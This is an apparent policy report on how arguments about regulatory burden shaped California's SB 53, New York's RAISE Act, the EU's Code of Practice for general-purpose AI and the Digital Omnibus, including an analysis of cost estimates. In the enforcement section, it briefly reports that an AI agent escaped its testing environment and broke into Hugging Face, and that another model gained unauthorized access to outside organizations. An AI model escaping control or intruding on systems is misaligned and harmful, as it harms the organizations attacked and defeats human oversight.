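As computing gets cheaper, a law with a FLOP threshold and no minimum cost covers more developers. The lighter duties in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply on this basis, and in this respect the two laws reach further than the bills they replaced. If prices fell tenfold, a 10^26 FLOP model would cost $10 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. The startup would have to publish the short report and report incidents, but would face the heavier duties only once its yearly revenue passed $500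 million.

The EU would have the larger problem, because a 10^25 FLOP model would then cost $1 million and still subject its developer to the systemic-risk duties. Epoch AI concluded that governments would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. The concern is reasonable, but it mainly supports updating the thresholds, which the Commission can do in the EU without a new law.

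### Investors and customers

The American Innovators Network argued, without giving figures, that investors prefer to fund companies in places that balance safety with speed, and that the RAISE Act could drive capital elsewhere. R Street's coalition, which also gave no figures, warned that California relies heavily on capital gains taxes, so losing even a few startups could hurt its budget.

An analyst could now test whether SB 53 affected investment in AI startups by comparing their funding in California and other states before and after Newsom signed the law in September 2025. The result would be hard to interpret because investment in AI grew quickly everywhere. The law also applies to developers based outside California, so an investor would not avoid it by backing a company in Texas.

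Large customers could also pass their legal duties on to startups through contracts, though opponents of the frontier rules have not produced a contract that does this. Such contracts are also less likely under these rules, because a developer's safety framework covers its own models, not its suppliers' products. In the EU, large developers of general-purpose models must give information about them to the companies that build on them, and the AI Office has opened a channel for those companies to report providers that break the rules.

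Contracts are more likely to affect startups under the high-risk regime. An employer that uses AI to rank job applicants has its own legal duties and may refuse to buy from a startup that can't supply the records it needs. If customers prepare early, they could ask for these records before the law applies to the startup.

### Do the rules protect large companies from competition?

Opponents are right that fixed costs favor large companies, because the same sum is a smaller share of a larger revenue. Midha called SB 1047 a "regressive tax", which fairly describes any rule with the same fixed cost for everyone. The description doesn't fit SB 53, which costs nothing for developers who train models with less than 10^26 FLOP and applies most of its duties only to developers with over $500 million in revenue.

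Even with a revenue threshold, established laboratories have another advantage, because they already do much of what the law requires. Anthropic told California lawmakers that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Its extra cost is therefore small, while a newer company that passes $500 million in revenue without a safety framework has to write its first one. The newer company can learn from its rivals' frameworks, which the law makes public.

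Some opponents accused large companies of seeking regulation to keep competitors out. Midha called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture", and Engine warned of "regulatory moats". Ng argued in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that the proposed Frontier Model Division would be an easy target for lobbyists who wanted to make open source more expensive. He wrote that the division's small board could have changed the threshold for fine-tuned models, so even small teams might have needed an auditor. This was a fair criticism of the June text, but less fair after the August amendments.

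The largest developers' positions don't fit the accusation well. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Meta criticized it, although both were more likely than any startup to benefit from a barrier to entry. Anthropic supported SB 53, but praised its exemptions for smaller companies. It also argued that without a law, laboratories might cut back their safety programs to compete. Anthropic would gain commercially from a rule that makes its rivals spend as much on safety as it does, but those rivals are mostly other large companies. The startups that Midha and Engine worried about would not have to spend anything.

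### Who made the claim, and which small developers disagreed

Several of the people and groups who spoke for small developers also had larger interests at stake:

- Andreessen Horowitz has invested in many AI startups, including Mistral, whose models are above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its "Little Tech" therefore includes companies that train some of the largest models.
- The American Innovators Network has had the backing of Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, according to press reports from 2025.
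- IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 founding members, including Hugging Face, Stability AI and several universities. Meta releases open models itself.
- Ng, a computer scientist known for his online courses, also runs AI Fund, which builds and finances startups.
- Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that SB 1047 would hurt academics, open-source developers and small companies. Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in her startup, World Labs.
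- Engine is a nonprofit that works with thousands of startups. Neither its letter nor the letter from R Street's coalition named any funders.

Li criticized SB 1047 but still supported some regulation. After Newsom vetoed the bill, she helped lead the expert group he convened, and SB 53 drew on its recommendations.

Some small companies and academics backed SB 53. Its registered supporters included the startups Elicit, Scorecard and Depict.ai, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and a research lab at New York University. The University of California also supported it, but stood to gain because the law begins planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, and gives priority to housing it at the university. Support for SB 53 doesn't show that these groups would have accepted SB 1047, which had heavier duties.

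### Did exemptions reduce the opposition?

Lawmakers have usually responded to complaints about the burden on small firms with exemptions. For SB 53, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed models below the computing threshold from the bill and required a shorter report from smaller frontier developers. They also dropped the independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

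Opposition to SB 53 became milder but did not end. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had fought SB 1047, and the technology trade groups CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for the earlier changes but opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it further. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group remained opposed. The California State Assembly's analyst cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. Because lawmakers weakened several parts of the bill at once, it isn't possible to tell how much the exemptions contributed to the milder opposition.

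In their joint letter, the three groups now objected first that the bill left out small developers. They argued that a small company can build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and asked for rules based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They also complained about fines for paperwork errors, the protection of trade secrets and the new whistleblower rules. Each of these objections concerned large developers' costs at least as much as startups'.

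The groups had expert support for their point about size. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the working group that Li co-led, acknowledged that thresholds based on company size can spare small firms that lack compliance staff, but advised against relying on them. Small companies can build influential and risky models, it explained, while large companies in other industries may come under the rules just for experimenting with AI. Lawmakers adopted the revenue threshold anyway, and kept some duties for every developer above 10^26 FLOP.

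New York followed California with the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's before she and the bill's sponsor reached a compromise. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Hochul's stated objection, in a signing memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the original bill placed broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity", not that it burdened small firms.

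By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change who counts as a frontier developer or a large one. It can recommend criteria based on what a model can do, which would address the trade groups' objection but could also bring smaller companies under the law.

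## How did burden arguments shape Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI?

Companies' complaints about burden helped make the Code of Practice lighter in several places between its first draft in November 2024 and its final text in July 2025. The drafters kept the core requirement that developers of the most capable models assess them for severe dangers before release. The company heads who asked for a two-year pause did not get it. None of the best-known objections included an estimate of what the Code would cost.

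### How the Code was written

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, but it doesn't say how. European standards bodies would normally supply the details. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) explains that this can take years, and the duties were due to start in August 2025. The Code was meant to fill the gap. Prović works for the AI Office, the Commission unit that organized the drafting and now enforces the rules, so the account comes from an interested party.

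The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Over 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part in workshops or sent written comments. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025.

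The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code. The chairs finished ten weeks late, so companies saw the final text only 23 days before the duties began on 2 August. They had a fair complaint, but the short notice mattered less because the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026. The Commission also said that during the first year it would treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

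The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must still meet the Act's duties and persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less administrative work and more legal certainty than developers that don't sign. The burden of the Code should therefore be compared with the burden of complying without it, which may be greater for some developers.

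### What companies objected to

The opposition became public in February 2025, before the third draft. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company would not sign the text as it stood. Kent Walker, his counterpart at Google, called the Code "a step in the wrong direction" and criticized its provisions on copyright and outside testing. The European branch of the trade group CCIA made similar complaints about outside risk assessments, and said the final text still placed a disproportionate burden on AI providers.

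One complaint was that the Code was too long and detailed. Prović agrees that it is more prescriptive than companies' earlier voluntary commitments, with templates, timelines and formal structures. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories to the final safety chapter must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, review the framework at least once a year, report the most urgent incidents within two days and keep records for ten years. These duties add administrative work, but a shorter Code would have left more legal uncertainty, which was companies' other complaint.

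Companies also argued that the Code went beyond the Act, and their best example was external evaluation. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, and its preamble allows either internal or independent external testing. The drafts made external testing an expectation, so the companies read the law correctly on this point. The chairs could answer that signing was voluntary, but the Code also shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act, and a developer that declined outside testing would have to explain why.

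The fees for external evaluation are small next to the cost of a frontier model. The Future Society's 2023 estimate for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP was about €410,000, or 0.02% of the investment. Even if that estimate were ten times too low, the fee would be only 0.2%. Delay is the more serious burden if a developer has to wait for an evaluator before release. When Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, Walker named slower approvals as a remaining worry, along with exposure of trade secrets and departures from EU copyright law.

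On 3 July 2025, a week before the final text came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies published an open letter asking the Commission to pause the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems for two years. They included the chief executives of Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and Mistral, a French AI developer. The signatories complained of unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex rules. A Commission spokesperson replied the next day that there would be no pause, and the general-purpose duties began on schedule. In November, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

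A week after the letter, Mistral announced that it would sign the Code. Its chief executive may have wanted a delay and still thought signing was the best choice once he was refused one. But by committing to the rules within days of asking for a pause because of their complexity, the company showed that it could operate under them.

The public statements from Meta, Google and the letter's signatories describe the burden without estimating it in staff hours or fees. The one large number in Google's announcement is a forecast of what AI could add to the European economy.

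### What changed between the drafts

The table compares the drafts with the final text on the points that companies and campaigners disputed most.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of safety commitments | 16 in the third draft | 10 | Shortened, partly by merging |
| External evaluation | Third draft: outside assessors examine the model's systemic risks before release, with exceptions | Outside evaluators test the model before release, unless a similarly safe model exists or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator | Softened |
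| Risks every developer must assess | First draft: six, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research | Four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Cut, with a general duty to look for other risks |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protections | Mainly a reference to existing EU law | Softened |
| Training data obtained from others | Third draft: reasonable efforts to check that whoever collected the data respected copyright opt-outs | No such measure | Cut |
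| Level of acceptable risk | Defined in advance and applied before release | The same | Kept |

The change to external evaluation lowers costs most for developers that release frequent updates. If a new version is about as safe as a model that has already been through the process, its developer can skip the outside test and the wait for it. The exemption carries a risk because the developer makes the first judgment about whether the two models are similar.

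The drafters also kept a second form of outside scrutiny, which takes place after release. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless they offer access to similarly safe models. They may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test in good faith and follow rules on responsible disclosure. They can delay publication of the findings for up to 30 business days, or longer if publishing would raise the risk. Small companies can ask the AI Office for help with monitoring. These requirements don't delay a release, which may explain why they drew less opposition.

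Company lobbying was not the only reason the list of risks became shorter. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and the chairs had a reasonable case that discrimination by AI systems doesn't depend on those capabilities. The change still angered some of the members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, and they wrote to the Commission in March 2025 that the third draft had made attention to fundamental rights voluntary. The final text partly reversed the change. According to CSET, developers must always assess the four named risks and are also expected to identify others, including risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

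Prović notes that the EU whistleblower law cited in the final text probably wouldn't protect employees in the United States, where most of the leading laboratories are. CSET describes some duties that remain, such as regularly telling staff about the company's protection policy and not retaliating against people who take their concerns to the authorities. The burden argument is weak here because protecting a whistleblower takes few staff hours, and the company mainly gives up control over what outsiders learn.

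Dropping the check on data collected by others removed a more substantial burden. A developer that buys or downloads a large collection of text often can't tell how it was gathered, and finding out could take many hours for each collection. The change hurts copyright holders, because a developer can now respect their opt-outs when it crawls the web itself and still use data from a collector that ignored them.

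### Access to the drafters

Campaigners argued that developers had won these changes through better access. In April 2025 two groups that track lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, criticized the separate workshops for model providers in *Coded for privileged access*. They complained that civil society groups had to rely mostly on large online meetings, where participants could submit written questions and vote on which ones the chairs should answer.

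Meeting developers separately made sense, because only they know how their testing works and what a given measure would involve. The objection is that their critics got no comparable opportunity. When developers explain in detail why a measure is impractical and critics can't question them, drafters will tend to overestimate the burden.

The results don't show that the developers controlled the text. They got less pre-release testing, fewer risks that they had to assess and weaker whistleblower rules, but they lost on whether to require external evaluation at all, on setting risk levels in advance and on the pause. The campaigners also can't show which changes came from the workshops and which came from written comments, which anyone could send.

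Safety researchers gave the final text a mixed reception. CSET judged that the safety chapter could meaningfully improve AI safety if enough companies adopted it, because developers must commit to an acceptable level of risk before commercial pressure builds around a release. Developers still choose that level themselves. CSET also criticized the limits on public disclosure. A signatory must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only when a model could be riskier than others already on the EU market, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk. Full reports go to the AI Office, so the quality of enforcement depends heavily on how its staff use them.

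### Did the safety chapter add much to what companies already did?

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on added burden. It compares the 16 safety commitments in the Code's third draft with safety frameworks, model cards and similar public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most of the individual measures, it found relevant quotes from at least five companies.

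The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research program at the University of Oxford, published the study on 11 July 2025, the day after the final Code came out. Siméon Campos, a co-author, founded SaferAI, a nonprofit that has since pressed the Commission to use its enforcement powers early. His affiliation matters less because anyone can check the study's quotations against their sources.

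The study weakens the claim that the Code's duties were new to the industry. If five competitors had already described doing something like a given measure, it was neither unheard of nor technically impossible. But Stelling and colleagues did not set out to measure cost, and they state that their report does not indicate legal compliance. The extra cost could still be substantial for several reasons.

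A relevant quote may cover only part of a measure in the Code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends €2 million a year testing its models for biological and cyber risks, and the Code also requires tests for loss of control and manipulation at the same cost per risk. The company's published framework would contain many relevant quotes about evaluations, but its testing costs would still double to €4 million.

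The quotes for different measures may also come from different companies. Five companies out of at least 13 is fewer than two in five, and one company might appear under most measures while another appears under only a few, giving the first a high business-as-usual share and the second a low one. An industry average would hide this difference.

A company may also do less than it has published, or do it only for some models. Under the Code it has to do the work each time, document it and defend it to a regulator that can impose fines. This adds legal costs, because a plan the company could revise at will becomes a duty. Some companies may have published their policies to prepare for the AI Act, in which case part of the apparent baseline was an early cost of the law.

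There are errors in the other direction too. Companies do work that they never describe in public, so the lack of a quote does not prove that a company doesn't follow a practice. The third draft was also more burdensome than the final Code, and some of the measures that looked new in March had been dropped by July.

CSET says the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". It cites reviews which found that companies had almost never defined an acceptable level of risk and that fewer than half reported substantial testing for large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. This is consistent with the study, because a company can describe a process for managing risk without setting the level at which it would stop. For companies with mature frameworks, the added cost probably comes from setting limits, testing for a wider range of dangers and producing evidence,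 and much less from writing the documents.

An analyst could turn the mapping into a cost estimate by asking a few signatories how many staff hours each measure took before and after they signed. No company has published those figures.

### Who signed and who refused

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories of the Code. The Commission's first list, published in August 2025, also named about two dozen others, mostly small European companies, along with IBM and the Canadian developer Cohere. It included no Chinese developer.

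xAI, the Elon Musk company that owned the social network X, signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the Code's copyright provisions overreach. So a company with a strong dislike of regulation accepted the part that deals with severe dangers, which is also the most extensive part, and rejected the shorter chapters. Google's remaining objections included copyright as well. For these two companies at least, safety testing was not the main obstacle.

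Meta refused the whole Code. Kaplan wrote on 18 July 2025 that it created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also predicted that it would throttle the development of frontier models in Europe and hurt companies building on them. The objection about scope has some merit for external evaluation, as described above. The objection about uncertainty is less convincing, since refusing the Code leaves Meta to work out for itself what the AI Office will accept. A company might reasonably prefer that if it thinks its own reading of the law would win in court, or if it releases open models and expects the Code's rules on preventing misuse to fit them badly.

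Refusing to sign the code didn't exempt Meta from any obligations. Prović expected developers that choose their own way to comply to face closer scrutiny. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the EU, writes that the AI Office expects developers either to have signed or to have met the requirements of the code's three chapters in another way. No public report shows that Meta has faced consequences for its choice so far.

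The safety chapter's drafters expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies at any time. Roughly 33 models were above the Act's threshold in 2025, but they came from just 12 developers, which is within that range. Prović sees a discrepancy between the estimate and the 33 models, but this compares companies with models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines. The Commission says on its AI Act help desk that the AI Office will continue to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these aren't enough. Mätzler, who has dealt with the office on behalf of providers, describes its approach before August as very cooperative.

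The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that not every provider received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. According to Virkkunen, it chose those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026)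 reported that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

Selecting recipients this way keeps costs down for companies that cooperate early. It also shows that external evaluation, the measure companies fought hardest during drafting, became one of the first things the regulator asked about.

The enforcement powers took effect just after a series of hacking incidents involving AI models. In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. A recent Anthropic model also gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, called the EU's response to the first intrusion "silence", according to Soares. Smaller companies have an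 interest in strict enforcement because they build on these models and can be victims of such attacks, while the heaviest duties fall on other companies.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the two companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the office had found them insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents at all (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so much may depend on whether the Act covers the models involved and the way the companies were using them.

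The AI Office has limited staff for cases like these. A Commission official told Soares that it employs 145 people, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, argued that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, which would also spare other companies.

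*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an early December Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations of the two companies before the end of the month. Both had signed the Code, which Meta did not sign, but the incidents prompted the inquiries, and signing does not appear to have counted against either company. A developer with €10 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to €300 million, more than 200 times The Future Society's estimate of the cost of complying with an early draft of the rules for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

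## What evidence supported Europe's Digital Omnibus on AI?

The European Commission had good evidence that companies could not yet tell how to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules, because the technical standards were late. It had much weaker evidence for its claim that amending the Act would save €297 million to €433 million a year. Three-quarters of the lower figure depends on an assumed cost of €1,000 per company. Most of the rest depends on a survey question that perhaps 15 companies answered.

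### What lawmakers changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. An omnibus is one law that amends several others, and this one mainly amends the AI Act. According to the published law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, approved the law on 29 June. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would have started.

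The table compares the final law with the proposal as described in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service.

| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring (originally August 2026) | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other tools exist, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
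| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) | Twelve months after the same confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Staff's understanding of AI ("AI literacy") | Duty passes from companies to the Commission and governments | Companies keep a softer duty |
| Registration of systems in high-risk areas that their providers judge not to be high-risk | Abolished | Kept, with a shorter form |
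| Simplified documentation for small firms | Extended to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm | The same |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Six more months | Four more months, until 2 December 2026 |

Nearly all the relief goes to companies under the high-risk regime. All small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies can now use a simplified quality management system, which the Act had reserved for the smallest firms. Lawmakers also moved AI in machinery from the Act's main high-risk rules to machinery law, part of what the trade associations behind DIGITALEUROPE's March 2026 letter had asked for.

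The Omnibus gives developers of frontier models little relief. It does not change the 10^25 FLOP threshold or the duties to evaluate models, reduce their risks and report incidents. The Code of Practice keeps its role, but the Commission can no longer approve it through a formal legal act and instead publishes an assessment of whether it is adequate.

The law changes more for the products these developers sell. The AI Office becomes the only regulator for most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Dealing with one regulator instead of 27 should save the company money. But the AI Office can also inspect the company's premises, demand access to its systems and, if the company breaks the rules, charge it for the investigation. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent,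 or child sexual abuse material, if that is their purpose or they lack reasonable safeguards against it.

### How the Commission calculated the savings

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accompanied the proposal and set out the calculation. It acknowledged that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the Act costs businesses, because most of it did not yet apply. Officials did have the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which put the maximum cost of a high-risk system at around €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures. A study the Commission ordered at the time gave €29,277 for a firm starting from nothing.

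The officials reached their total by adding five items.

| Measure | Calculation | Claimed saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Companies no longer have to ensure AI literacy | 1.65 million companies × 13.5% that use AI × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| High-risk duties wait for standards | 34% × (€100–500 million for compliance + €100 million for verification) | €68–204 million |
| The AI Office supervises more systems | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
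| Simplified documents for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × 25% of €8,000 | €2.5 million |
| No registration of systems judged not high-risk | 1,485 companies × 2.5 hours × €40 | €148,500 |
| Total | | €297.2–433.2 million |

Niestadt puts the saving at up to €429.5 million, the same estimate without the €3.7 million for public authorities. None of the savings for businesses comes from duties specific to frontier models.

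#### The €1,000 assumption

Since February 2025, the Act had required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Ending that duty accounts for 75% of the lower total and 51% of the higher one.

The Commission showed no data that lead to its average of €1,000 per company. In its survey of companies, 36% of those who answered put the extra yearly cost of the literacy duty at up to €10,000, and about 28% put it higher. The Commission chose a much lower average because almost half the respondents had more than 750 employees, and so more people to train, and because many firms would train their staff without a law. Those reasons support a lower average, but not €1,000 in particular. At €300 per company the saving would be €67 million, and at €3,000 it would be €668 million.

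The Commission also described €1,000 as the most companies would pay on average. The resulting €222.75 million is therefore a maximum, but the lower total includes the full amount.

Lawmakers then rejected the change that was meant to produce this saving. Under the European Union's final text, companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The new wording may still save money. In the Commission's survey, 54% of respondents said they were already training their staff but had paid extra because the duty was unclear. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. Without the literacy item, the claimed total falls to between €74 million and €210 million a year.

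#### Small errors and a missing item

The figure for small mid-caps contains an error. The European Commission estimated that the EU has 38,000 of these companies, that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the Act's requirements affect about 10% of the developers. Multiplying these numbers gives about 520 companies, not the Commission's 1,250, and a saving of about €1 million. Leaving out the 41% gives about 1,270, so the officials probably skipped that step. The error barely affects the total.

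The Commission also omitted savings that could matter more. It estimated that about 7,000 more firms would benefit from the simplified quality management system but didn't estimate how much they would save, although the 2021 study had counted such systems among the Act's largest costs. If each firm saved a hypothetical €10,000 a year, the total would be €70 million, slightly more than the Commission's lower estimate for the delay.

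### Rebuilding the 34% increase

The estimated saving from the delay is based on the 2021 impact assessment, which assumed that technical standards would exist. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law, and in some cases it can assess its own product instead of paying an outside body. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires and may have to pay for an outside check. The Commission estimated that the lack of standards would raise costs by 34%.

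The number comes from the same survey as the literacy figures. The Commission questioned signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had pledged to apply some of the Act's requirements early, and received 44 responses between 16 and 30 September 2025. Respondents chose from ranges and could skip sections. On the question about costs without standards, 40% gave no figure.

The Commission did not show how it averaged the answers. The table below is a reconstruction that uses the midpoint of each range, 80% for the open-ended top range, and zero for respondents who gave no figure.

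| Expected increase in costs | Share of answers | Value used | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | 20% | 80% | 16.0 points |
| 50–80% | 13.33% | 65% | 8.7 points |
| 20–50% | 26.67% | 35% | 9.3 points |
| No figure given | 40% | 0% | 0 points |
| Average | | | 34 points |

The result matches the Commission's figure, so officials very probably calculated it this way. If so, they counted every company that could not give a figure as expecting no increase. The average among companies that did give one is about 57%. Using that average would raise the estimated saving from the delay to between €113 million and €340 million a year. Even 57% may be low, because it treats "over 80%" as 80%. The Commission's method would therefore have understated the burden and weakened its own case.

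The 57% isn't reliable either. The percentages fit 15 answers, split three, two, four and six, but they would also fit 30. If there were 15, one company switching from "no figure" to "over 80%" would raise the Commission's average by more than five points and its higher estimate by €32 million. The companies were also predicting the cost of duties that had not started. Volunteers for the AI Pact may have been better prepared than other firms, but any company that wanted a delay had a reason to choose a high number.

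The Commission also listed the saving as recurring every year, but the extra cost would end once standards existed, and the delay lasts 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products. Even if every company had 16 months, the Commission's figures would give a one-off saving of €91 million to €272 million.

However, companies avoid the whole cost of the duties while the delay lasts, not only the extra 34%. By the Commission's figures, that is €200 million to €600 million a year. Leaving out this saving makes sense for companies that will pay the same cost later.

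### Late standards and missing guidance

Missed deadlines supported a delay independently of the 34% figure. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for the standards in May 2023 and updated the request in June 2025. The two bodies missed their deadline of 31 August 2025, less than a year before the duties were due to start. Many governments also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. Some of these authorities approve the outside bodies that certify high-risk products, so a company that needed a certificate might have had to wait or look for a certifier in another country.

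Companies complained mainly about not knowing what to do:

- In a public consultation in spring 2025, 62 companies that develop AI, or 77.5% of those that answered, named the lack of standards, guidance or other tools as their main obstacle. Uncertainty about which rules applied to them came next, with 52.
- In the AI Pact survey, 75% of those who answered named unclear requirements and a lack of guidance, and 52.5% named the late standards.
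- In a separate panel of small and medium-sized firms, 30% named uncertainty about the law's scope and 18% named access to standards and guidance. Only 12% named a lack of resources, and 8% named bureaucracy or duplicated procedures.

These companies complained about legal uncertainty. They chose to respond, so the percentages do not describe European business as a whole. But all three groups gave similar answers, and anyone can check that the standards bodies missed their deadline.

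There were alternatives to a delay. According to Niestadt, small firms that answered the Commission's call for evidence asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. The Commission was responsible for some of the missing guidance, and was still preparing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk when it proposed the delay. Consumer groups and some standards bodies warned that delaying the rules would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

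The delay also puts companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage, because they have already paid for work that their competitors can now postpone.

The Commission wanted the duties to start a set time after it confirmed that standards or other tools were available. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for the Parliament's internal market committee, warned that this could make planning harder if companies could not predict the confirmation. Lawmakers solved that problem by setting fixed dates, but the duties will now start in December 2027 whether or not the standards exist. If the standards bodies are late again, companies will face the extra cost that the delay was supposed to prevent.

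### Costs the Commission did not count

The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticized the Commission for estimating savings but no costs. The think tank pointed out that, under the Commission's own manual, officials should consider indirect costs and lost benefits alongside savings.

Its clearest example is registration. The Act lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk, even in a sensitive area such as hiring, if the system does only a narrow or preparatory task. The provider must then register the system in a public database, so that authorities and the public can see which companies have exempted themselves. Abolishing this duty would have saved each company about €100, but authorities would have had to find these systems in some other way. Three extra officials across the EU, at the €60,000 a year the Commission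 assumed for an official's pay, would have cancelled the total saving of €148,500. The EU's data protection authorities also opposed the change, and lawmakers kept the duty but shortened the form.

The Delors Centre made a similar point about AI literacy. If governments and the Commission took over the task of encouraging training, they would have to pay for it, and the Commission's estimate left out that cost.

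In its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission argued that the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no policy options that an impact assessment could usefully compare. Niestadt notes that the EU's guidelines require an assessment whenever the Commission has a choice between alternative policies. The Commission had such a choice, because it could have kept the original dates, chosen a shorter delay or fixed new dates from the start. Within eight months the Parliament and the Council had chosen different solutions on the start dates, AI literacy and registration.

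The Commission had a better argument about time. It made its proposal less than nine months before most of the high-risk duties were due to start, and a full impact assessment could have taken much of that time. The Commission could still have published a short comparison of possible start dates.

It also argued that the delay was proportionate. The delay would postpone some protection of people's rights, but the requirements would stay the same, and without the delay companies might have found the rules impossible or extremely expensive to apply. The missing standards support this argument, but neither the Commission nor the Delors Centre estimated how much harm the rules would have prevented during the delay.

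Some of the protection lost under the final law will be permanent. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The delay moves that cutoff later, so a hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on sale without meeting the duties as long as its design stays much the same. Many tools will probably lose the exemption because companies update software often, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

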